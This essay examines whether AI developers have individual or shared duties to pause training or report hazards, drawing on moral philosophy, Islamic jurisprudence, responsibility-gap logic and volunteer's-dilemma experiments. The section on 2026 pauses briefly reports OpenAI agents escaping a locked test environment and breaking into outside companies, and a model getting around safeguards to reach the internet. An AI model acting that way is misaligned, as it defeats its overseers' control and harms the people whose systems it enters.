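This evidence calls for a little caution, because a company that would rather not pause has a motive to say that its rivals leave it no choice. But many of the signers were asking for something that would restrain their own employers, and they named the US government as the party that should start.

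The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws put the responsibility back on the developers. In a 4 September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called on the leading companies to work together and said coordinated efforts to slow development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Eight days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay that called for a slowdown. Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes his proposals:

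- Leading developers give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops.
- The developers agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from democratic governments.
- The United States and other countries seek agreements with authoritarian governments, beginning with bans on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

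Anthropic committed to outside evaluators immediately and without conditions. It could do so because they can watch its safety practices whether or not anyone watches its rivals'. The other two proposals needed the agreement of other companies or countries and remained proposals.

The replies were warm. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the need to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would adopt the evaluators too. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and pointed to his own idea that competitors should review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind connected the essay to his proposal for an industry standards body, which would test models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. In Business Standard's account, none of the three committed his company to stop training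 any model.

### The pauses of 2026

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two outside companies. Altman said this forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused again in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

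These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is OpenAI's own description, but a plausible one.

But they are weak evidence about duties that need every developer to act. OpenAI had a duty from the start to deal with misbehaviour by its own systems. By pausing, it could stop those systems from breaking into anyone's computers, whatever Anthropic or Google did, so it could not have excused inaction by saying that the others wouldn't pause. When Gao wrote that nobody would stop alone, he was talking about the race between companies, in which a lone pause achieves much less.

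Anthropic's delay in November is a better test. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. As the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted more time for security and alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. It also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

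Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness also limits what a lone delay can achieve, as it did when B was two months behind A. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged, in notes to his essay, that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. That research would make up for some of the lost time. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and was transferring more than 100 other employees.

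Amodei still rejected a complete stop. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is the "the others won't" argument applied to countries. He also cited AI's benefits and his belief that Anthropic could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't. Unlike his argument about authoritarian states, that promise doesn't depend on what anyone else does.

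Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* gives the sceptic's view. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The November announcement was partly old news, because the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October. Anthropic had also released new models on 9 November. The author believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic alone decides when the delay has served its purpose.

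Tech Trenches also recalls an Anthropic pledge from June to slow down only if every rival did the same, and calls it a pledge "that never has to be kept". This is a fair complaint about any duty that requires every developer to act. Each developer can sincerely promise to pause if all the others do, but if one never makes the promise, none of them has to pause. The November delay did not depend on rivals doing the same.

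It is hard to tell how much the delay cost. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, but a major stock index was adding the company at the close, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that the delay did no harm.

### Whether one developer's pause prompts others

A developer that pauses alone may persuade some others to pause, contrary to the assumption so far that its sacrifice would leave their plans unchanged. Askell and colleagues point out that if one company shows more trust in another, the other has reason to return it, and that trust can grow this way or collapse.

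The two-developer table shows how much A's pause would have to influence B for A to benefit from going first. Suppose B is only 10 per cent likely to pause on its own. If seeing A pause would raise that to 30 per cent, A loses 90 units on average by going first and 100 by carrying on. So A should pause even though B probably won't. This doesn't work in the prisoner's dilemma version unless B also expects to lose something by carrying on, such as A's future cooperation.

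Amodei gives a more practical account of how good practices spread. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had won them over. He says that once a few recruits have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes the method but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to please Anthropic, and so give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want.

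The clearest example from 2026 of one developer's commitment spreading to another is embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to hosting them on its own, and OpenAI followed within days. Thezvi thinks neither has delivered the full employee-like access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Letting evaluators in is also a much smaller sacrifice than halting the training of a flagship model, so the example doesn't show that a pause would spread as easily.

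The evidence about pauses themselves is thinner. Anthropic's delay came after OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI's example may have made it easier. But both companies had been through a summer of security incidents, which would explain the two decisions just as well, and Amodei gave Anthropic's own standards as the reason. Nor did OpenAI's pause bring the field to a halt: Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. (It must have trained that model earlier, so the release doesn't show that Anthropic was exploiting the pause.)

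A few hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. They also proposed that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards before crossing each successive threshold. Neither Business Standard nor UA.News mentions a matching delay at OpenAI in its account of the two announcements, although a few days is little time to expect one.

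According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival companies follow comparable standards, which makes pausing alone unattractive. OpenAI seems to fear pausing in vain more than it wants to exploit a rival's pause, and if so, better information would help. But rivals can't copy a pause they can't see, and Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check its delay.

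OpenAI's proposal has the same weakness. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code, and that the company's essay doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the limits.

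Some theoretical work supports building institutions rather than relying on example. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), a game-theoretic study of cooperation between countries, concludes that suitable institutions increase cooperation both on goods that depend mostly on the smallest contributions and on goods that depend mostly on the largest. In his November essay, Amodei also argued for institutions, writing that only putting the rules into law would ensure widespread compliance. He proposed letting government agencies or licensed testers block dangerous models, and requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. If regulators enforce such a law, an American developer can no longer say that its American rivals won't wait, though it can still say so about developers abroad.

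Another possibility is to reduce the number of parties that have to act. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose halting the production of chips that can train new frontier models, while allowing chips that only run approved ones. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for producing such chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. To cheat, a developer would need hundreds of thousands of training chips for months or years, and would have to hide what it was doing. An effective pause would then depend much less on developers trusting their rivals and much more on the governments that control a few suppliers.

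## What each developer owes, and who is at fault if nobody acts

A company can hold duties in its own right. *The Tripartite Model* (Collins 2019) attributes this to how companies make decisions. Developer A has a board, managers and ways of settling disagreements. Its staff generally accept the results even when they would have chosen differently, and when they carry out a decision, A acts through them. A can also take moral considerations into account, whether or not it does. Collins calls a group like this a collective. Even three friends at the beach form one if they talk until they agree on where to have lunch.

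A, B, C and D aren't a collective, because they have no procedure for making decisions as a group. They could become one, like the corporations in Collins's examples that get together to fix prices. She divides all other groups into coalitions, whose members openly share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it, and combinations, whose members don't. Rivals often form only a combination, because "A wins" and "B wins" are different goals, even if both developers describe their goal as winning. But the four developers may form a coalition to get the fault fixed, since they may share that goal just as everyone in a café shares the goal that no bomb goes off there.

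Philosophers disagree about whether a group that can't make decisions can still have a duty to report the fault.

### Three views of the group's duty

Collins thinks the four developers can't hold a duty as a set, because a duty is supposed to guide its bearer in deciding what to do, and the set never decides anything. She takes the claim that the developers ought to get the fault reported as "mere shorthand" for duties that each developer has separately. The main one is that each member has "a duty to be responsive to the others", with the aim of either bringing about the outcome or forming a collective (quoted in Gendreau 2020, *Group Duties*, a review of Collins's book).

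If Collins is right, A should contact B, C and D tomorrow, find out whether any of them has reported, say what it intends to do, and act on the replies. If none of them replies, A should write to the authority. Pausing may require more. Collins (2013), in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, argues that when only a collective could do what is needed and none exists, individuals can have duties to take steps towards forming one. Developers that can't arrange a joint pause by phone might therefore have a duty to help set up a body that can decide for all of them.

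Schwenkenbecher (2013) agrees in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations* that only agents hold duties, but she thinks several agents can hold one jointly. Two people can perform a dance together without forming a third agent, and she thinks they could likewise jointly hold a duty to dance.

*Joint Moral Duties* (Schwenkenbecher 2014) gives a real example from 2011, when a collision left a motorcyclist under a burning car. Passers-by tried to lift the car, failed because there were too few of them, and succeeded once there were eight. None of them could have lifted it alone, so none had an individual duty to lift it. But if each had only a duty to help, and everybody had walked past, each would be guilty of not helping and nobody would be guilty of failing to save the man. Schwenkenbecher finds this hard to accept. Collins might reply that refusing to help is bad enough when someone's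 life depends on it.

Any of the four developers can send a report alone, whereas the burning car needs several people to push it. Each developer can therefore have its own duty to report, and a joint duty seems unnecessary. But Schwenkenbecher's rule about when someone may leave the work to others carries over well. She holds that a member of the group must contribute unless it has good reason to believe that too few others would, or that enough others are *already* contributing. So A should report tomorrow unless it has good evidence that another developer is doing so, and a prediction that B will report isn't enough. She adds that a passer-by who leaves before she can be certain that enough people are pushing has failed in her duty, even if the others save the man. By that standard, A has also failed if it kept quiet and B happened to send a report without A's knowledge.

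Others think that a group can have a duty without being an agent. In 1970 Virginia Held described a case in which bystanders watch one person beat another to death, although two or more of them could very probably subdue the attacker without serious injury. She considered the whole random collection morally responsible for failing to act as a group. Schwenkenbecher replies that the individuals failed, and that there was no additional agent that could have failed.

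Bill Wringe extends the idea to everyone on earth, who he thinks share an obligation to see that everybody's basic needs are met. The world's population can't act on that obligation as it stands, but Wringe thinks one party can have an obligation that another has to act on, as when children ought to be quiet in a theatre and their parents have to see to it. Schwenkenbecher objects that a parent can't have a duty *that someone else* do something. That objection is hard to reconcile with Krogh and Herrestad's manager, whose obligation an assistant fulfilled, though the manager, unlike the world's population, was at least an agent.

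*Distributing Collective Obligation* (Aas 2015) quotes the principle Wringe uses to derive members' obligations from a group's obligation. If a set of actions would together amount to the group's doing what it must, each member with an action in the set has a pro tanto obligation to perform it, meaning an obligation that something weightier can override. A report from any one of the four developers would be enough for the group to have reported, so the principle gives each of them an obligation to report. A should therefore report tomorrow unless something more important prevents it, and if the others do the same, the authority will get four reports.

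For a report, then, the practical differences are small. Nobody here thinks A may wait without finding out what the others are doing.

### When A doubts that the others will pause

The disagreement is wider if all four must pause and A doubts that the others will. On Wringe's principle, A has a pro tanto obligation to pause even if A is certain that B, C and D won't. Aas finds such obligations pointless. For example, if a towing company has agreed to remove a car but its owner hasn't provided anywhere to put it, the driver needn't hitch the car to the truck.

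Schwenkenbecher excuses a developer once it has reason to believe that the others won't do their share. But if all four developers announce that they won't pause, each gives the other three a reason to carry on, and all four are excused. Schwenkenbecher thinks this can't be right, and that each must at least try to persuade the others to pause.

If each developer only promises "I will if you will", they can all wait for someone else to go first. Schwenkenbecher adopts a solution from the philosopher Robert Goodin, in which each says, "I will if you will and I will (if you will if I will)". With two developers, A and B, the part in brackets commits A to pausing once B has promised to pause if A does. If B makes the same two-part promise, both must pause. The pledge that Tech Trenches criticised, in which Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did the same, seems to contain only the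 first half.

Aas asks for something less formal. A member of a group with a duty must do its part unless it is both unsure of the others and ready to act if they become ready. He imagines the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula, who are the only people able to remove him and can do it only together. Surveillance prevents them from plotting, and a failed attempt would have horrible consequences for whoever started it. Aas thinks no single guard has to strike first. But he thinks any guards who would have held back even if the others had started are at fault, although their doubts about the others were reasonable.

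By this standard, a developer isn't excused just because its rivals won't pause. It must also be willing to pause if they would. Outsiders can't observe this willingness directly, but they can ask whether the developer has worked out what a pause would involve and told its rivals what assurances it would need.

Not knowing whether others will act is sometimes no excuse for doing nothing. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, describes two strangers in separate rooms, each with a red button. If both press, a person trapped under a log goes free, and if neither does, that person will probably die. She expects most people to agree that each must press, though neither knows what the other will do. That seems right, but pressing a button requires no sacrifice, whereas a developer that pauses alone may lose a great deal.

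### A duty that lapses once enough people act

Islamic law has for centuries had a name for duties like the duty to report. Jurists call them *fard kifaya*, or duties of sufficiency, as distinct from *fard 'ayn*, duties that each person must perform, such as the daily prayers. The standard example of a duty of sufficiency is to wash, pray over and bury the dead. Once enough people have done it, the duty lapses for everyone else. If nobody does it, everyone who knew of the death and could have helped is at fault. Jurists often treat returning a greeting the same way. When someone greets a group, one reply is enough, but if nobody replies, everyone in the group has done wrong.

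"Enough" may mean one person or several, since carrying a coffin takes more people than returning a greeting. If only one person in the village knows of the death, or only one is able to bury the body, the duty becomes that person's alone. Similarly, if B, C and D had never heard of the fault, the duty to report it would fall on A alone.

Most classical jurists held that a duty of this kind falls on everyone and lapses once it has been fulfilled. A minority held that it falls only on an unspecified part of the community. The majority view fits better with the rule that everyone is at fault if nobody acts, because it is hard to see why everyone should be guilty of neglecting a duty that only some of them had.

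The rule is clear once the job has been done or neglected, but people have to decide whether to act before they know which it will be. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi, a theologian and jurist who died in 1210, thought the duty must depend on what people have good reason to believe, because they can't know for certain what others are doing. He accepted the awkward consequence that if each group thinks another will probably do the job, the duty lapses for all of them and the job may never get done.

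### "Another developer will report, so I needn't"

Al-Razi's case is almost exactly the four-developer problem. Developer A's excuse is that it doesn't need to send a report, because one is enough and another developer will send it.

One report is enough in the example only because the example assumes it. Real reports sometimes go to the wrong inbox, leave out a crucial detail or aren't believed. Suppose that each report has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing to get the fault repaired. A second report then cuts the chance that the fault remains from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. That saves the world 90 units on average, more than the 20 it takes to send the report. A third report would save only 9 more, so it isn't worth sending. More generally, a second report only has to make a repair more likely by over 2 percentage points to be worthwhile.

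Developer A needs evidence before it relies on another developer to report. B, C and D have the same strong reason to report as A, but they also have the same excuse for not reporting, which is that someone else will. If A finds that excuse convincing, it should expect the others to find it convincing too, and then nobody reports. So A needs to know something about B in particular, such as that B has drafted a report or has always sent one before.

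Schwenkenbecher describes the same problem in a case where a train has pinned a man against a station platform. If enough of the dozens of commuters nearby push, the train will tilt and he can get out. Each commuter can correctly reason that her push is unlikely to make the difference and that someone else could always take her place. Everyone on the platform can reason this way, so too few may push and the man may die.

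Schwenkenbecher's remedy is what she calls we-reasoning. Each commuter should ask, "What should *we* do?" and then do her part, rather than ask, "What should I do, given what the others will do?" For example, suppose two players who can't communicate each choose X or Y. They both win a large prize if both choose X, a small prize if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. A player who asks only for the best response to the other learns only to match the other's choice. Yet nearly everyone picks X immediately, and Schwenkenbecher thinks this is because they start from what is best for the pair. She cites economics experiments as evidence that people reason this way, but says she knows of no study of we-reasoning about moral decisions.

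We-reasoning helps the four developers less. It rules out silence, because no developer that asks what "we" should do will answer "nothing". But it leaves four equally good plans, each with a different developer sending the one report, so A learns only that one of them should report, which it already knew.

Schwenkenbecher's advice to the commuter includes encouraging others to push. She also thinks people should give each other the evidence they need to work out their duties, which is probably the more useful suggestion for developers. If A reports, it should send B, C and D a copy, so that they don't have to guess whether A has reported when they decide to stay silent.

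Even if A is right that another developer could report, A may still have to. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer thought it obvious that you are just as obliged to pull a drowning child out of a pond when other people, no further away than you, have also noticed the child but are doing nothing. The child is in as much danger as if they weren't there. Singer's point still allows A to keep quiet once B has reported, because by then the danger has gone.

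Some philosophers reply that Singer asks too much of the people who do act. Liam Murphy argues that the duty to do good is a shared project, and that each of us is required to do only what would be our fair share if everyone did theirs. The burden of the report is 20 units, so A's fair share would be 5, and A may well ask why it should bear four times that because its rivals don't do their share.

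That complaint is reasonable, but A should take it to B, C and D, not to the people whose computers are exposed. Since A can't send a quarter of a report, it can send the whole report and ask the other three for 5 units each. Fairness is a more serious objection to pausing, because A may lose an enormous amount and a rival that carries on may also take its customers.

### How sure A has to be

Sometimes A has a good excuse for not reporting. If it has seen B's report and the authority's reply, there is no point in reporting again. A therefore needs to know how confident it must be that B has reported before it may stay silent.

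Let *q* be the probability that nobody else reports, *L* the loss that a report would then prevent, and *c* the cost of reporting. If A reports, it pays *c* whatever the others do. If it stays silent, it risks *L* with probability *q*. So A should report if

*q* × *L* > *c*

If A counts only its own losses, *L* is 100 and *c* is 20, so the limit for *q* is 20 per cent. As in the two-developer case, A can then justify silence by self-interest only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that someone else will report. If A counts everyone's losses, *L* is 1,000 and the limit for *q* falls to 2 per cent, so A must be at least 98 per cent sure to justify silence.

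The number of other developers matters only because it affects *q*. If B, C and D decide independently, A can be 98 per cent sure of a report only if each of them is at least 73 per cent likely to send one. To meet the selfish limit of 80 per cent, each need only be 42 per cent likely. But their decisions may not be independent, because rivals with similar lawyers may all stay silent for the same reason. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that all three will stay silent on the same advice, *q* is at least 10 per cent, five times the 2 per cent limit.

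Silence is easier to justify when reporting is more burdensome. If A lost 200 units by reporting, it would never report out of self-interest, since reporting could save it at most 100. Counting everyone's losses, A should still report unless it was at least 80 per cent sure that another developer would.

The rule so far leaves out the option of asking. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that another developer has already reported, and would lose 1 unit by phoning round to check. If A stays silent, the expected loss to the world is 100 units. If A reports at once, it loses 20. If A phones first and reports only if nobody else has, it loses 1 unit on the calls and has a 10 per cent chance of losing another 20, for an average loss of 3 units. Phoning is clearly best if the answers are quick and honest. Collins would have A do roughly this anyway.

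A also can't stay under the limit by deliberately not finding out whether anyone has reported. Schwenkenbecher argues that our duties depend on what we would believe if we had been conscientious about the evidence. If A would have learned from a phone call that nobody had reported, it can't excuse itself by saying it was 98 per cent sure that someone had.

### Who is to blame afterwards

Suppose all four developers kept quiet, and an AI system then used the open connection to break into strangers' computers. Under the test in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), an agent is responsible if the bad outcome happened and the agent had an available action that would have prevented it no matter what the others did.

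Jiang and Naumov's main example, taken from Joseph Halpern, is a river with two factories on it. The fish die only if both factories pollute, so if both do, each is responsible because it could have saved the fish by staying clean. Jiang and Naumov use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that more than one agent is responsible for the same outcome. In the strict sense, the term describes how people behave rather than who could have prevented what. They say that shared responsibility often leads to diffusion in the strict sense, but their own results are mathematical and involve no observations of people or companies.

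In the reverse case, a prisoner on death row asks for clemency, which in many American states requires both a clemency board and the governor to agree. Suppose both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have saved him alone, so by the test neither is responsible for his death, and there is a responsibility gap.

The four silent developers are like the factories. Each could have prevented the break-ins with a single report, so each is responsible, and the others' silence does not reduce its responsibility. The jurists reached the same verdict about the unburied body. If preventing the harm had required all four to pause, and none had, they would be like the board and the governor, and nobody would be responsible for the harm.

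A gap appears as soon as the job takes two developers, even if it doesn't take all of them. Saving the fish takes two of Björnsson's three neighbours, so if none of them gives up the solvent, nobody is responsible under the test.

Deciding in a fixed order can sometimes close a gap in responsibility. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team whose rules require one woman and one man to wear the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles choose independently, arrive in red, white and blue, and face disqualification. None of them could have guaranteed a match. But if Bob and Charles choose first and Ann sees their choices, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team still fails.

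Having the parties act in turn doesn't help with the prisoner case. If the board refuses first, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board couldn't have been sure that the governor would agree. Acting in turn also doesn't reduce the number of silent developers at fault, because a developer that can prevent the harm alone can still do so when its turn comes.

When developers decide in turn whether to pause, the order matters only for the last one. If A, B and C have publicly paused and D then carries on, D alone is responsible, because its pause would have prevented the harm. If D goes first and carries on, nobody is responsible under the test.

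(Jiang and Naumov's main theorems concern how hard it is to check an arrangement for gaps and diffusion. In general it is very hard, and they prove that no efficient procedure exists for either, given standard assumptions in computer science. With four developers and two options each, there are only 16 combinations, and anyone can check them by hand.)

### Objections to the test

Jiang and Naumov open with a true story that is also a good objection to their own test. One of them had an uncle who braked at a yellow light, and the lorry behind hit his car and broke his neck. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to avoid the collision by braking, but the uncle could have avoided it by driving on. Under the test, the uncle is therefore responsible and the lorry driver is not. Most people would want to know how closely the lorry was following, but the model leaves that out because it was settled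 before the two choices the model covers. Similarly, a developer that couldn't have prevented a harm by pausing in June might have been able to arrange a joint pause in March.

The test's result also doesn't depend on what each agent knew. If D had never heard of the fault, it could still have sent the authority a report, in the sense that nothing prevented it, so under the test D would be as responsible as the three developers that knew. Nor does the result depend on how much a developer would lose by reporting, so one that would have gone bankrupt is exactly as responsible as one that would have lost an afternoon.

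The test's result also doesn't depend on whose job it was to report. Suppose the four had agreed that B would report, and B falsely told the others that it had. A, C and D could each have reported too, so by this test all four are responsible. This seems wrong, because the test measures who had the power to prevent the harm, while B's fault is mostly that it broke its word.

Jiang and Naumov draw their test from the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. They credit this principle to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in order to reject it. In his best-known kind of counterexample, a man does something wrong of his own accord, unaware that somebody was standing by to force him if he hesitated. He couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems fully to blame. Jiang and Naumov also treat the ability to do otherwise as sufficient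 for responsibility, but the principle, even if true, makes it only necessary.

A rival test asks whether an agent's own action guaranteed the harm. Jiang and Naumov mention this as the "seeing-to-it" form of responsibility, under which the board and the governor are both responsible because each refusal was enough to seal the prisoner's fate. For the four developers, the two tests give opposite answers:

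| What happened | Could A alone have prevented the harm? | Did A's choice alone guarantee the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| One report would have been enough, and all four stayed silent | Yes, so A is responsible | No, so A is not responsible |
| All four had to pause, and all four carried on | No, so A is not responsible | Yes, so A is responsible |

Neither test is satisfactory alone. It would be strange to excuse each of four companies for letting a disaster happen on the grounds that any of the other three might have stopped it, or to excuse four companies that each made a disaster certain.

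Schwenkenbecher blames the individuals in both kinds of case. When everyone's help was needed, a single refusal was enough to make the effort fail, so each person who refused can be to blame for the whole failure. She thinks the same applies when more people are present than are needed. If four of six bystanders must help and nobody does, each should have counted herself among the four until she had reason to believe four others were acting. By this reasoning, each silent developer should have regarded itself as the one that had to report.

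She makes an exception for people who contributed, or took credible steps to get the others to act, and so had good reason to think that too few would join in. If A offered to pause and proposed terms to B, C and D, and all three refused, then B, C and D are to blame. If none of the four raised the subject, none of them has this excuse. Even if the test is right that no developer could have prevented the harm alone, each could have made the offer without the others.

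## The volunteer's dilemma

Developer A should report if it thinks the risk that nobody else will is big enough. But B, C and D are also guessing whether A will report, and each bases its decision on that guess. To work out what A should expect, we have to solve for all four decisions together.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann published the simplest version of this problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. In this game, one player's sacrifice saves everyone, and each player would prefer that someone else make it. *Let George Do It* gives the example of a hazard that nobody reports because everybody believes someone else will.

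The game has *n* players, who decide at the same time and without talking whether to act. A player that acts loses *c*. If nobody acts, every player loses *b*. Because *c* is above zero but below *b*, each player would rather act than have nobody act. The four-developer example is this game with *n* = 4, *c* = 20 and *b* = 100.

### Four solutions and no way to choose

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In one equilibrium, B reports and the others stay silent. B loses 20 units but would lose 100 if it stayed silent too, while A, C and D lose nothing but would each lose 20 by reporting. There are three more like it, in which only A, only C or only D reports. With *n* players there are *n* such equilibria, and in each the group loses *c* in total, the smallest loss possible.

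Universal silence isn't an equilibrium, because any developer could save 80 units by reporting. A situation where two developers are certain to report isn't one either, because each could save 20 units by leaving it to the other.

The developers therefore have four equally efficient solutions, and each developer prefers the three in which it does nothing. If they are identical and can't talk, any reason A finds to leave the report to B is also a reason for B to leave it to A. They could go by alphabetical order, but only if all four thought of it, and A might find reverse alphabetical order just as natural. Nobody will report if each developer settles on a solution in which another one does.

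### How often nobody acts

Since identical players have no basis for choosing differently, game theorists look for an equilibrium in which every player acts with the same probability, *p*. This is called a mixed equilibrium because each player mixes its two options at random.

If A reports, it loses *c*. If it stays silent, it loses *b* only when the other *n* − 1 players stay silent too, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1). A is willing to leave its choice to chance only if both options are equally good. If reporting were better, A would report for certain, and so would the others, but then A would do better to stay silent. So in the mixed equilibrium

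*b* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*

Dividing by *b*, taking the root and rearranging gives

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1))

The probability that nobody acts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)). The table shows the results for *c* = 20 when developers count only their own loss of 100 units and when they count the whole world's loss of 1,000.

| Developers | Each reports (*b* = 100) | Nobody reports (*b* = 100) | Each reports (*b* = 1,000) | Nobody reports (*b* = 1,000) |
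|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 98% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 42% | 12% | 73% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Very many | Near 0% | Near 20% | Near 0% | Near 2% |

As the group grows, each developer becomes less likely to report. This is diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense, and it happens even though no developer is confused or cowardly.

The extra developers don't make up for each one staying silent more often. A is indifferent between reporting and staying silent only if the chance that all the others stay silent is exactly *c*/*b*, or 20 per cent, however many others there are. Nobody reports if the others are silent and A is silent too. A is silent more often in a larger group, so the chance that nobody reports rises towards 20 per cent.

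A probability of 42 per cent can represent what B, C and D don't know about A, such as whether its lawyers are currently worried. It doesn't have to mean that A decides at random whether to write to the authorities, which companies don't normally do.

In the mixed equilibrium, silence and reporting have the same expected loss, so each developer loses 20 units on average and is no better off than if it had reported. Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, point out that some theorists doubt whether it is rational to play such an equilibrium. On John Harsanyi's theory, the players should act. If all four developers did so, they would send four reports and waste 60 units, and each would have an incentive to stay silent instead. But outsiders would be better off, because in the mixed equilibrium they have a 12 per cent chance of losing 600 units.

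### Good will without coordination

If each of four developers cares about everyone's losses as much as its own, the chance that nobody reports the fault falls from 12 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. The fault would still go unreported in about one case in 180.

More good will wouldn't remove the remaining risk. If the four must all use the same probability and choose independently, a 73 per cent chance of reporting is already best for the world. The world then loses about 64 units on average, 58 of them from making reports, most of which are redundant. If all four reported for certain, the world would lose 80. A single agreed report would reduce the loss to 20, but the four would need some way to decide who sends it.

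Some evidence suggests that people volunteer more for those they care about. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016), in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, asked 250 students in Switzerland to imagine a two-player game with electric shocks. A volunteer would receive one shock, and if neither player volunteered, both would receive two. In the mixed equilibrium, a selfish player volunteers half the time. A player who counts the other's shocks as their own should volunteer 75 per cent of the time. When the students imagined playing with the person closest to them, 87 per cent volunteered, compared with 68 per cent for a superficial acquaintance.

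The students thus volunteered more than they should have according to the calculations, even for near-strangers. But the shocks were hypothetical, and it is easier to volunteer for those than for real ones. A company also probably cares less about a competitor than a student does about an acquaintance.

### Do larger groups really fail more often?

The economist Mancur Olson claimed in 1965 that larger groups fall further short of providing what their members need. The mixed equilibrium is consistent with his claim, but the results of most experiments on the volunteer's dilemma are not.

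Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, tested groups of several sizes in the laboratory. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew, though the theory predicts a rise.

*Application*, a textbook chapter that reanalyses their data, reports that groups had 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 members. Everyone received 1 if somebody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, so *c*/*b* was a quarter. The table compares the mixed equilibrium with the rates from a model that the chapter fits to the students' choices. The chances that nobody acts are calculated from those rates.

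| Group size | Each acts, equilibrium | Nobody acts, equilibrium | Each acts, fitted | Nobody acts, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 50% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 21% | 24% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 22% | 20% | 7% |

The fitted model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, especially when the two are close in value. These errors pull everyone's rate of volunteering towards 50 per cent. In a group of 12, they raise the rate from 12 to 20 per cent, which cuts the chance that nobody volunteers by two-thirds. Individuals also differed more than this model allows, so Goeree and colleagues tried versions in which some people enjoy volunteering, or dislike doing so when somebody else has volunteered too.

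Weesie and Franzen had found much the same in a postal survey of students in Berne, from which they analysed 465 replies. The students were told that they were in groups of 2, 4 or 8 and that a volunteer would secure 100 points for every member. When volunteers had to give up 40 points, 46 per cent of students volunteered in pairs and 24 per cent in both fours and eights. At those rates, at least one person volunteers in 71 per cent of pairs, 67 per cent of fours and 89 per cent of eights, compared with predictions of 84, 70 and 64 per cent. Weesie and Franzen concluded that a victim should hope for a large group of bystanders.

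*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (Ginzburg, 2025) reports that experiments support the prediction that each person acts less in a larger group, but typically not the prediction that the group fails more. Ginzburg suggests that acting takes effort, if only to remember or to avoid a mistake, and that a larger group can therefore be either more or less likely to succeed. In his model of voters looking for information, having more contacts leaves people better informed about easy facts and worse informed about hard ones. If hazards work similarly, adding developers would help with a fault that anyone can confirm in an afternoon, but could make things worse with one that takes months to establish.

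The laboratory results are only mildly reassuring about A, B, C and D. Groups of six or more do better than theory predicts, but the fitted failure rate for a group of three is no better than the equilibrium rate. If the larger groups do better because of random errors, companies may benefit less than students do, since a student can volunteer by pressing the wrong button but a company is unlikely to send a regulator a report by accident.

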